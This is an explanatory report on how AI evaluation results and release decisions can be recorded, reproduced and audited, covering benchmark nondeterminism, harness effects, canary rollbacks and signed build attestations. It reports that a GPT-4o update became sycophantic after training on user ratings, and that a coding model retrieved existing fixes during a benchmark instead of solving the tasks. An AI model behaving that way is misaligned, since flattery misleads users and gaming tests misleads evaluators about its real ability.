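Engineers can remove the deliberate randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), a method called greedy decoding. Even then, the answers can change because computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the type and number of chips and on the batch size, which is how many requests the chips process together. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model chooses, and the model then continues its answer from a different token.

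Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. They used greedy decoding and 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, accuracy in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points across the set-ups. That is enough to push a model from 81 per cent to below 80. On a competition test with only 30 problems, one model's standard deviation was 9 points.

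With 32-bit numbers, the MATH500 figure fell to 0.23 points or less, but memory use and running time doubled. Yuan and colleagues also built a version that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It was nearly as stable and used 34 per cent less memory than the full 32-bit version. They didn't test models above 70 billion parameters, so the effect on the largest models could differ.

Small differences between runs have more chances to grow in tests of agents. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using three models and two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which should remove random choice. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. In *SaaS-Bench*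 (2026), the same agent's score on a single office task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started in an identical state each time.

A model's overall score can also stay stable while its individual answers change. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a text over several steps instead of writing it token by token. One model answered a set of language questions at several guidance scales, a setting that trades closeness to the prompt against variety. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, but an average of 9.5 per cent of the questions switched between right and wrong from one scale to another. On another test, varying the number of random samples behind each answer gave a standard deviation of 4 points.

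Fang and colleagues' older result files don't consistently include the random seed (the number that starts a random sequence) or the numerical precision. In three sets of runs, the batch size also changed between 1 and 32, so they can't attribute the differences to the setting they meant to study. They reran some experiments with every field recorded.

### Memory limits, harnesses and graders

Agents write and run programs during a test, so their scores also depend on the computer they are given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared one Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings, with the same harness and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's own specifications.

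As the engineers loosened the limit to three times the specified resources, fewer tasks crashed, but the score barely changed because most of the crashing runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent could use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing large software packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they write any of the solution. In a second experiment, on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, providing five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

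A test's memory setting consists of two numbers, the amount of memory the system guarantees and the amount at which it kills the program. Anthropic had set them equal, while the official leaderboard's provider let programs briefly exceed the guaranteed amount. Both could therefore have recorded the same memory specification while running the test under different conditions.

The evidence on harnesses is more mixed. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o solved 21.5 per cent of hard tasks with a harness built for them and 6.7 per cent with a general one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro with one harness and 55.4 per cent with another. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when they all used the first harness.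 In another case it describes, a new prompt and other harness changes raised an unchanged model's score from 52.8 to 66.5 per cent, though the prompt's share of the gain is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model, but many of their figures come from public leaderboards. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of two models, each run with three harnesses on the same 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, mostly no more than chance could explain, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. A 50-task comparison could easily miss a difference of a few points, so a gate that allows small margins should record the harness even if Zhang and colleagues overstate its importance.

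Even "solved" needs a definition. Vats and Golev give one combination a pass rate of 38 per cent, or 19 tasks out of 50, but their breakdown of outcomes counts only 17 as solved, which would lower the score by 4 percentage points. Perhaps the other two runs passed their tests and then ended in an error.

Missing tasks can also change whether a model passes. According to Epoch AI, a research group, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of trouble with the test infrastructure. If a model solved 390 of those 477, its score would be 81.8 per cent of the problems it attempted but 78.0 per cent of the full set. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, the model would pass on the first score and fail on the second.

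The test itself can also change between runs. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks in version 2.1, and several that no model had solved became solvable. A new grader can change the score even when the answers stay the same.

### Contamination in training and during the test

A score can also stay the same on every rerun and still be wrong. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed research that used machine learning and found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their definition of leakage includes data contamination and related mistakes, such as giving a model information it wouldn't have when making a real prediction. When they corrected these errors in research on civil war, complex models lost their large apparent advantage over older statistical methods in predicting conflict. They proposed a form on which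 researchers explain why each kind of leakage is absent from their work.

Language models are trained on much of the public internet, which makes it harder to check whether they have already seen a test's answers. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used an agent to audit transcripts from SWE-bench Pro. In 63 per cent of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' later history, that model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. Some of the decline may reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online manuals.

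The tasks may also be faulty. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. A company that used the benchmark to decide whether to release a model can recalculate its old verdicts without those tasks if it kept the result for each one, but would have to run the test again if it kept only the total score.

### What a gate record needs

Each of these failures points to a field that would have helped someone explain the score or correct it.

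| Field | Failure that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Metric, pass mark, comparison, and treatment of errors and missing tasks | The 477 problems; the two counts of solved tasks |
| Number of attempts, with every score | A 79 per cent model that passes on one of three tries |
| Test version and list of tasks run | The 28 tasks revised in Terminal-Bench |
| Output and grade for each task | Totals that hid changed answers in Fang and colleagues; broken tasks found later |
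| Model version, numerical precision, chips and batch size | Different answers under greedy decoding in Yuan and colleagues |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Older result files that Fang and colleagues couldn't fully interpret |
| Harness version, prompts and tools | The 9.5-point gap in Zhang and colleagues |
| Guaranteed and maximum memory, processors and time | The 6-point gap at Anthropic |
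| Internet access and files within reach | Fixes retrieved during the test, as Cursor found |
| Grader version and instructions | New grades for unchanged answers |
| Provenance of training and test data | The errors that Kapoor and Narayanan found in 17 fields |

The software should capture these values from the running system. Fang and colleagues intended to use particular software versions, but their saved files don't confirm that every run used them. A training record marked "exclude" has the same weakness if the reasoning is included anyway.

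Evaluators already record much of this information. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, writes a log that lists the task, model, sampling settings, software packages and code version. The log also contains the messages, output and score for each task, and Inspect can grade a saved log again without calling the tested model. But the log has no standard field for a release threshold or the decision that followed the test. If another company hosts the model, the evaluator needs that company's help to record the chips or batch size.

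Inspect and other evaluation programs write their results in incompatible formats, according to *Every Eval Ever* (2026). The project offers a shared format into which people can convert those results, with fields for the model's identity, the source of the result, the generation settings, the benchmark and the meaning of the metric. An auditor could then use one program to compare tests from ten companies. A gate record would also need the rule and the verdict.

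### A gate that returns its reasons

Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes an interface that would supply those two things. The release software sends the gate a set of measured values, along with the model's identifier, the code version, the time and who made the request. The gate compares each value with its threshold and answers "pass", "block" or "throttle". For the invented benchmark, the central part of the reply might be:

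```
decision   pass
metric     accuracy
value      0.806
threshold  0.80
rule_id    release-7
```

The reply also gives an audit number and lists the supporting files with their digests and signers. If the decision is "block", the release software stops. The gate writes a manifest that repeats the values and thresholds and points to the evidence.

Anyone can now see why 0.806 passed, which is an improvement on a bare "pass". But the reader still needs the rule itself, because `rule_id` only names it. In one of Catapang's examples, a chatbot recommends refunds to 65 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of another. Catapang says a rule of "greater than 0.1" would flag the difference of 0.10, but 0.10 isn't greater than 0.1. Changing the rule to "0.1 or more" might not help, because standard computer arithmetic gives 0.65 − 0.55 as 0.09999999999999998. The record therefore needs the exact comparison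 and any rounding, or at least a digest of the rule.

The gate also relies on the software that calls it for the measured values. If that software had left out 23 tasks, the gate's reply would contain the wrong score. Catapang presents only a design and a plan for testing it, so nobody yet knows how often such a gate would block safe models or approve harmful ones.

### An audit that an outsider can recompute

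Many releases replace an older model, and the company mainly wants to know whether the new one is worse. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes an audit for such releases. The audit relies on the fact that when both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. The change in the error rate, Δ, therefore can't be larger than the share of inputs on which they disagree, ρ.

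The audit begins by running both models on live inputs and counting disagreements, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It uses the count to calculate a range for ρ that stays valid however often somebody checks it. Suppose the company will tolerate a rise in errors of less than 1 percentage point. If the top of the range falls to 0.7 per cent, the audit can return "safe" without anyone labelling any answers.

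If the models disagree more often, the software picks some of the disagreements at random and people determine the right answers. Each input then receives a value:

Z = A × (L / π) × D

A is 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree. L is 1 if the software requested a label, and π is the probability that it would. D is +1 if only the new model is wrong, −1 if only the old one is wrong, and 0 otherwise. If π is 0.25, a labelled case in which only the new model is wrong counts as +4, because it represents itself and three similar unlabelled cases. The average of all the Z values estimates Δ.

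The software also keeps a range of possible values for Δ. It maintains a running score of the evidence against each value and discards a value when its score reaches a fixed limit. The audit returns "safe" when the top of the range is below 1 point and "regression" when the bottom is above zero.

The record contains the tolerance, the confidence level, both ranges, the verdict, when the audit stopped, how many labels it used and how they were chosen. Given the logged Z values, an outsider can repeat the calculation without either model and confirm that the range crossed the boundary when the company said it did.

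Balachandran replayed 4,290 audits on pairs of models with known error rates. The range for the difference in error rate contained the true value in all but one. The audits caught 651 of the 660 updates that increased the error rate by at least 2 points, with no false alarms. At a tolerance of 1 point, 56 per cent of the harmless updates that qualified for approval needed no labels. Those on which the two models disagreed more needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every input.

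The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended text that a person or another model has to judge, which excludes most chatbot answers. It also fails if the decision to label an input depends on the outcome, for example because a user complained. And "safe" only means not much worse than the previous model, so ten correct approvals, each with a tolerance of 1 point, could add up to a fall of nearly 10 points.

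### Recomputing the verdict from stored outputs

An exact rerun may be impossible even with a perfect record, because the provider may have withdrawn the model or changed the interface. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that several harnesses stopped working when OpenAI removed one option from two of its models. Cost is another obstacle. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run on Terminal-Bench 4.0. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, repeating that run would cost $21,600.

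Recomputing the verdict from stored answers takes much less computation than rerunning the test. An outsider checks the answers against their digests, grades them again, counts the right ones and applies the release rule. This can reveal a wrong threshold, missing tasks, a faulty grader or an arithmetic mistake. For 500 written answers of 2,000 words each, the files take up about 6 megabytes. They may reveal the test questions, so the company would have to limit who receives them.

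Terminal-Bench's version numbers show how much of an earlier result evaluators can reuse. If the first number changes, they must rerun the test, because the tasks, prompts or resources are different. If the second changes, they can regrade the existing outputs. If the third changes, for example after a correction to the documentation, they can reuse the old scores.

The stored outputs have to include everything the grader used. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight. The transcript contains that claim, but only the airline's database shows whether the reservation exists, so the record needs the result of the database query. If the grader is a language model, the record should also include its replies, because grading the same outputs again could give a different result.

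Recomputing a score from the stored answers can't establish that they came from the named model. If the model is still available, a partial rerun would help. If the record shows 81 per cent of answers right but the model's true rate is 60 per cent, a rerun of 50 tasks should produce about 30 right answers, while the record shows about 40 for the same tasks. Such a small sample would expose a large fraud but couldn't distinguish 81 per cent from 79.

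It also can't remove chance from a close result. A recomputed score of 403 out of 500 is above the 80 per cent pass mark, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 77 to 84 per cent. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times independently, and calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect a given difference. A company could also require the lower end of the interval to be above 80 per cent. With a one-sided 95 per cent interval, a model would need about 414 right answers, and one with a true rate of 81 per cent would pass only about one time in six. The company would approve fewer models that fall short, but it would need a much longer test to avoid rejecting good ones.

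## Rollbacks: Argo Rollouts and the GPT-4o withdrawal

Many companies keep testing a new version while they release it, because live users do things that no test set covers. Argo Rollouts' *Concepts* describes a common method, the canary release. A small share of users gets the new version while the rest stay on the old one, and software compares measurements such as the error rate with set limits. If the measurements stay within the limits, the software moves more users to the new version, and otherwise it returns everyone to the old one.

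Argo Rollouts is open-source software that manages such releases on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. It can manage any program, including one that serves an AI model, and it writes something close to an embedded record of each decision.

### How a canary analysis reaches its verdict

Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery* gives the example of a new version of a guestbook application. The new version starts with 20 per cent of the traffic and gains another 20 points every ten minutes. Once it has 40 per cent, Argo Rollouts starts querying Prometheus, a database of measurements, every five minutes for the proportion of requests that succeeded. A measurement passes if the proportion is at least 95 per cent. If too many measurements fail, Argo Rollouts returns the new version's traffic to zero.

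Engineers write these rules in a template. For each release, Argo Rollouts creates an "analysis run" that copies the query, the success condition and the failure limit from the template, then adds the measured values and the verdict. An invented run, shortened and rearranged, might contain this:

```
metric            success-rate
query             sum(irate(istio_requests_total{...
service-name      guestbook-svc.default.svc.cluster.local
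successCondition  result[0] >= 0.95
failureLimit      3
measurements      14:20  0.97  Successful
                  14:25  0.93  Failed
                  14:30  0.91  Failed
                  14:35  0.92  Failed
                  14:40  0.90  Failed
phase             Failed
```

If someone lowers the template's threshold to 0.90 the next day, this run still contains 0.95. According to the code documentation in pkg.go.dev's *metric* (2025), Argo Rollouts also stores the final Prometheus query, with the names filled in.

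A reader who has a copy of the rule can also check it for mistakes. One sample template in the documentation checks the error rate and accepts any value up to 0.95, so a release in which 95 per cent of requests failed would pass that check. Somebody probably copied the number from the success-rate template. A reader could not find the mistake from a record containing only "error-rate: Successful".

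The guestbook query may have a subtler problem, because it counts requests to the whole service. If that address covers both versions, the old version's successes can hide the new one's failures. For example, if the new version fails 10 per cent of its requests and the old one fails none, the overall success rate is 96 per cent when the new version receives 40 per cent of traffic, and the measurement passes. The measurement fails only once the new version receives more than half of the traffic.

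When there are no requests, the success rate is zero divided by zero, which computers report as NaN ("not a number"), and the outcome depends on the template's exact conditions. If the only condition is `result >= 0.95`, the measurement fails. If the template also defines failure as `result < 0.95`, neither condition holds, so the run is inconclusive and the release pauses until a person resumes or aborts it. A third sample template accepts NaN as a success.

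A reader needs the version of Argo Rollouts to interpret even a copied rule, because the documentation describes `failureLimit` in two ways. In one passage, a limit of 3 ends the analysis at the third failed measurement. In another, the limit is the number of failures allowed, and 0 allows none, so a limit of 3 would end the analysis at the fourth failure, as in the invented run. None of the sample runs includes the version.

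### What the analysis run leaves out

The run records the query's result but not the data behind it. A value of 0.93 could mean 14 successes in 15 requests or 93,000 in 100,000, and only the larger sample is convincing evidence of a fault. The counts stay in Prometheus. Once Prometheus deletes them, a reader can still check that 0.93 is below 0.95 but can no longer check that 0.93 was correct.

By default, Argo Rollouts also keeps only the latest ten measurements for each metric, which cover less than an hour if taken every five minutes. In a three-hour release, some of the failures that led to the rollback may be gone from the record by the end.

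A verdict of "Successful" can also mislead auditors, because Argo Rollouts gives it to some analysis runs that never finished. In its blue-green releases, all traffic switches at once, and engineers can set a timer for the switch. If the timer runs out before the analysis finishes, Argo Rollouts marks the run successful and switches anyway. It also marks a run successful if the run ends early without exceeding its failure limit.

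Argo Rollouts doesn't keep runs for long. Its *Rollout Specification* sets a default history of five successful and five unsuccessful runs, so a team that releases daily would lose the record of a good release within a week. A maintainer, replying to a1exx-k's *ttlStrategy is missing from analysis-template and cluster-analysis-template* (2025), explained that Argo Rollouts also deletes a run once Kubernetes has removed the version it evaluated. Engineers can set a lifetime for runs they create separately, which in the documentation's example ends half an hour after the result.

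A company that expects complaints a year later therefore has to copy the runs elsewhere. A run with two metrics and ten measurements of each takes a few kilobytes, so 10,000 runs would fit in less than 100 megabytes. The copies would reveal internal addresses and error rates but needn't contain passwords, because a run can refer to a password by name and leave its value in a separate store.

### Which version is running now?

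After an automatic rollback, the recorded settings can list a version that is no longer running. Argo Rollouts' *FAQ* describes how this happens for a team that keeps its intended settings in Git, a system for tracking changes to files. Version N is running, and an engineer enters version N+1 in Git. The new version fails its analysis, so Argo Rollouts returns the machines to N and marks the release "Degraded". It doesn't write anything to Git, so Git still lists N+1, as does the release's own specification.

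Argo Rollouts' *Rollouts Abort* warns that if an aborted release leaves that state, the software will try the new version again. Anyone who saved only the specification would later misidentify the version that was serving customers.

The analysis run could settle this, because engineers can pass it a digest of the settings for both the old and the new version. The guestbook example, however, passes only the service's name.

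A rollback needs the old version's configuration as well as its name. In *ArgoRollout & ArgoCd : Configmap update issue during rollout*, a user reported that after a failed analysis and an automatic rollback, the old version couldn't start because another tool had deleted its configuration. A digest would have identified the missing file, but the engineers needed a copy of it to restart the service.

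There may also be no earlier version to return to. Akuity, which sells a related tool called Kargo, warns that if no version has ever passed verification, the tool performs no rollback and gives no error. An empty rollback log could then mean that every release was healthy or that the tool couldn't have withdrawn a bad one.

### Automatic rollback of AI models at Uber

Uber uses canary releases for its machine-learning models, which make more than 15 million predictions a second at peak. *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes safeguards that Uber introduced in the first half of 2025. A new model first gets a small share of traffic. If error rates, response times or processor use cross their thresholds, software restores the last known good version without waiting for a person.

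Uber also produces a standard report for every training run, covering data quality, the inputs that mattered most and the model's test results. For over 75 per cent of critical online uses, it runs the new model alongside the old one on the same live inputs before any user sees the new model's predictions. Uber doesn't describe a particular rollback or say what its software records when one happens.

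The listed triggers detect a model that crashes or slows down, but a chatbot can give harmful answers quickly and without technical errors. Uber also monitors a model's predictions and can block its promotion if they look wrong. It has not yet fully extended these methods to generative AI, where it expects to need checks for problems such as false statements and policy violations.

### How OpenAI released and withdrew the GPT-4o update

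In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

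People decided both to release the update and to withdraw it. Before the release, benchmark results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

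OpenAI's staff had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. They released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What ChatGPT users got |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update in stages | The old model or the new one |
| 26–27 April | Watched early use and feedback | The new model |
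| Late on 27 April | Changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | The new model with changed instructions |
| 28–29 April | Restored the previous model over about 24 hours | The new model or the previous one |

The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also uses, in part, to judge its trials. Training had therefore pushed the model towards answers that would do well in the trial. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Automatic canary analysis with a rule such as "promote if the share of thumbs-up ratings doesn't fall" would probably have promoted the update.

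### Would a fuller record have stopped the release?

Adding the configuration and every test score to the record would probably not have changed the decision to release the GPT-4o update. The people who approved it already knew that the tests looked good and that some testers were uneasy. They lacked a test for sycophancy and a rule that let the testers' doubts block a release.

A release form that listed known risks, with a required result for each, might have helped. "Sycophancy: not tested" would have appeared beside the good scores, and somebody would have had to approve the gap explicitly. They might still have approved it, since OpenAI's staff considered the testers' doubts and went ahead with the release anyway.

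A detailed record would have been more useful for explaining the failure. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A record of the reward signals and their weights couldn't identify the cause by itself, but engineers could use it to retrain the model, leaving out one change at a time, and see which mattered.

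Outsiders have only OpenAI's account, which omits the test scores, the size of the trial, the number of testers with doubts and the names of those who approved the release. Users had even less information when the update came out. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes lacked detail.

OpenAI responded mainly by promising to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the trial results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and committed to announcing even small changes, along with their known limitations.

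### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

Four months later, Anthropic had to work out what to roll back while several faults overlapped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three separate faults intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another was a server misconfiguration that corrupted some output. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip.

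The faults affected different models and hardware at different rates, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. Willison quotes the company in *Anthropic* as saying that its own evaluations didn't detect the decline. Users could also keep complaining about the other two faults after one was removed, which would make a correct rollback look like a failure.

FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* gives the dates of the fixes. Anthropic rolled back the misconfiguration on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September. It rolled back the compiler fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. The routing correction reached Google's Vertex AI service on 16 September and Amazon's Bedrock on 18 September.

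A single end date would therefore mislead some customers. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice that gave 4 September as the end of the routing fault. A company using Claude through Bedrock could have read that on 10 September and wrongly ruled out the fault as the cause of a bad answer. Anthropic also added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

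The record of each request needed the server group, the type of chip and the compiler version as well as the model's name. The faults were in the infrastructure, so "Claude Sonnet 4" was the correct label for both good and bad answers and couldn't distinguish them.

Privacy controls made the diagnosis harder. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, explains that the company limits engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers often couldn't examine the conversations that would have helped them reproduce a fault.

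Engineers could have done part of that work with configuration records, without exposing any conversations. Suppose one server group handles 10 per cent of requests but accounts for 40 per cent of complaints. If each complaint carries a request identifier, an engineer can see from the counts alone that something is probably wrong there. The engineer may still need a few real conversations to find the exact fault, and the company could ask users to share them.

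### What a rollback record needs

A rollback record has to identify both the version withdrawn and the version restored, but even detailed designs can omit them. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes AI agents that decide when to withdraw a release. Its sample log includes the agent's model, the policy version, the inputs, a confidence score and whether a person overrode the decision. The log gives the final action as "rollback" but doesn't name either release version.

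For the bank chatbot that failed at noon and was back on its old version by 12:10, an adequate record might be:

```
withdrawn    chatbot 7.3, sha256:b21e...
restored     chatbot 7.2, sha256:4f9c...
             settings of 9 May, [full text]
trigger      failed replies 6 per cent (312 of 5,200)
             limit 2 per cent; 1 per cent before update
decided      12:08:10, release software, rule 14
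completed    12:10:05, all servers
not undone   4,888 replies delivered by 7.3
             37 payments sent on customers' instructions
```

The counts let a reader judge whether the rise could have been due to chance. The two times matter because some customers were still talking to version 7.3 after the software decided to withdraw it. The settings appear in full so that engineers can restart the old version even if somebody has deleted the original file.

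The release software can fill in most of these lines, but it may not have a record of the payments, which are in the bank's own systems. Somebody has to match the chatbot's conversations with those payments, which is possible only if each conversation's record names the version that handled it. OpenAI would have needed the same information to find the people the sycophantic model had advised. A conversation's date alone wouldn't have been enough on 28 April, because some users were already back on the previous model while others were still talking to the new one.

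## Signed build records in software: in-toto and SLSA

The rollback record for the bank's chatbot identifies each version by a digest. An engineer can use the digest to confirm that a file is version 7.2, but not to find out how it was made. Programmers write and review source code, and build software turns it into the file that customers install. If an attacker tampers with the build software, the installed program can steal passwords even though every reviewer approved the source.

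*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a simpler attack, in which an attacker steals a maintainer's login and uploads a malicious file directly. Both attacks have hit npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Maintainers build a package on whatever machine they like and upload the result, so the registry has no authoritative record of how they built it.

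Two open projects offer a format for such a record. in-toto defines signed statements about software, called attestations. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a build attestation should contain and grades how well the build service resists tampering.

### From a finished file to a signed statement

Suppose a company uses a hosted build service to make monitor-runner 1.9, the program that runs its chat monitor. When the build ends, the service computes the digest of the finished file and writes a statement about it. Shortened, it might be:

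```
subject        monitor-runner-1.9.tar.gz, sha256:8e1f...
predicateType  SLSA provenance, version 1
builder        hosted build service
parameters     repository example/monitor-runner
               workflow release.yml, branch main
dependencies   source code, commit 91c4...
               build image, sha256:2d7a...
```

The subject ties the statement to one exact file. The predicate type identifies the kind of statement, so software can interpret the remaining lines correctly. In SLSA provenance, the builder is the service that ran the build, and the parameters are the inputs chosen by people outside the service. The resolved dependencies are the source code and other material the build fetched.

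The service encodes the statement, places it in an envelope and signs it. The signature covers both the statement and its format.

Anyone who downloads the file can compute its digest, compare it with the one in the attestation's subject and verify the signature. They also need to check that the builder and repository are the ones they expected, because an attacker can build a malicious package from their own repository and get a valid attestation that names that repository.

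Provenance rarely contains enough information to repeat the build. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries and compared the results with the published files, ignoring differences that don't affect how a program runs. On npm, they matched about 27 per cent of packages without provenance and 53 per cent of those with it. But when they rebuilt the second group without using its provenance, the match rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Projects that publish provenance do better mainly because they have tidier build practices.

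In a typical failure, the maintainers of a package called tidesurf had built it with version 3.2.3 of a tool called Cython. The source files didn't specify an exact version, so the rebuild used version 3.2.6, which generated different code. Solarin and colleagues also tried rerunning the original release workflows of 210 packages, which improved the result for only five.

### The verification summary

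Checking every attestation for every package is a lot of work, so SLSA lets somebody else do it once and publish the result. In a verification summary attestation (VSA), a verifier states that it checked a file against a policy and whether the file passed. A VSA is similar to the gate record that Catapang proposes for AI models, but companies already sell and use software that writes VSAs.

SLSA's *Verification summary* defines the fields. For the invented program, a VSA might contain:

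```
subject             monitor-runner-1.9.tar.gz, sha256:8e1f...
verifier            release-checker 2.3
timeVerified        2025-02-10 09:14:02 UTC
policy              monitor-release.policy, sha256:d40b...
inputAttestations   provenance, sha256:7a92...
                    vulnerability scan, sha256:13ce...
verificationResult  PASSED
verifiedLevels      SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_2
```

The policy is a separate file:

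```
builder      hosted build service
repository   example/monitor-runner, branch main
build level  2 or higher
scan         no critical flaws; at most 30 days old
```

A year later, the company discovers that monitor-runner 1.9 contained a flaw that became public in late January 2025. An investigator finds that the scan dated from 2 January, so it was 39 days old when the verifier accepted it. The policy file shows that the limit was 30 days, so the verifier should have returned FAILED. If the file hadn't been kept, the investigator couldn't rule out that the limit was 60 days or that the policy didn't mention scans, and the company couldn't tell whether to repair the verifier or write a stricter policy.

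| Question | All files kept | Policy lost | Input attestations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this exact file pass, and when? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How old was the scan? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How old could it be under the policy? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did PASSED follow from the policy? | Yes | No | No |

Readers can understand the build level without the policy because SLSA publishes a definition of each level. A company that defines its gates using a public standard therefore has less to archive.

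A digest does little to hide a short, predictable policy. Someone who knew the whole policy except the number of days could try 1, 2, 3 and so on until the digest matched.

SLSA requires less than the example includes. The specification requires an address for the policy but not a digest, although a later SLSA draft recommends one. SLSA (2025) gives a sample VSA for source code with only an address. If the owner edits the policy at that address, a reader may apply the new version to an old decision without noticing, which is worse than finding the file missing. The list of input attestations is also optional, but a verifier that includes any must include all those it used, each with its digest. SLSA has no standard field for why a file failed, so the reader has to apply the policy again to find out.

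Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate* describes a product that records a digest of the policy's content, whereas Macaron, a verification tool from Oracle, copies the whole policy into each summary. In the example in Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations*, the policy is about 430 characters long, so storing it in 10,000 summaries would take roughly 4 megabytes. This storage would matter more for a policy engine that logs every request.

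Even Macaron's record isn't fully self-describing. The policy requires a program to pass three checks, but the record contains only their names. The code for the checks is in Macaron, and the policy's first line loads another file whose text isn't in the record either. A reader therefore needs a copy of Macaron 0.6.0, the version listed in the record. The format also has no field for the input attestations, so the reader can see the policy but not which evidence Macaron examined.

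SLSA designed the VSA partly so that a producer could leave out sensitive details, such as a confidential supplier or an unannounced security fix, and still prove that somebody had checked the build. Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* describes a team that uses one to keep its build pipeline private. Customers then have to trust the verifier, and SLSA tells them to accept only particular pairings of signer and verifier. For example, GitHub can sign for GitHub's build service but not for Google's deployment service.

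### Public logs of signed statements

A company could still sign two contradictory summaries and show each to a different customer, or withdraw an embarrassing one and deny it existed. Public transparency logs make both harder.

Many build services sign through Sigstore, a free signing service, without keeping a long-lived secret key. Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains in *A Difference Without a Distinction* that Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to the identity of the build workflow. A later reader therefore needs evidence that the build service signed before the certificate expired. The time of the entry in Sigstore's log, Rekor, can provide that evidence.

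Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until a single digest, the root, covers the whole log. To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies one neighbouring digest from each level. A log of a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof takes less than a kilobyte. Another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator deleted one, anybody who had saved yesterday's root could detect the deletion.

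If customers insist on proof that a statement is in the log, a signer can't give them a secret one. The signer can publish a correction, but the original stays in the log. Maintainers can also search the log for statements that somebody else signed in their project's name. PyPI (2024) says the log helps against the compromise of either PyPI or a project.

The log's operator might still show different logs to different people, so outsiders need to compare the roots they received. AIREP, a format for AI decision records proposed by Abak (2026), has an independent witness sign the latest digest for a similar purpose.

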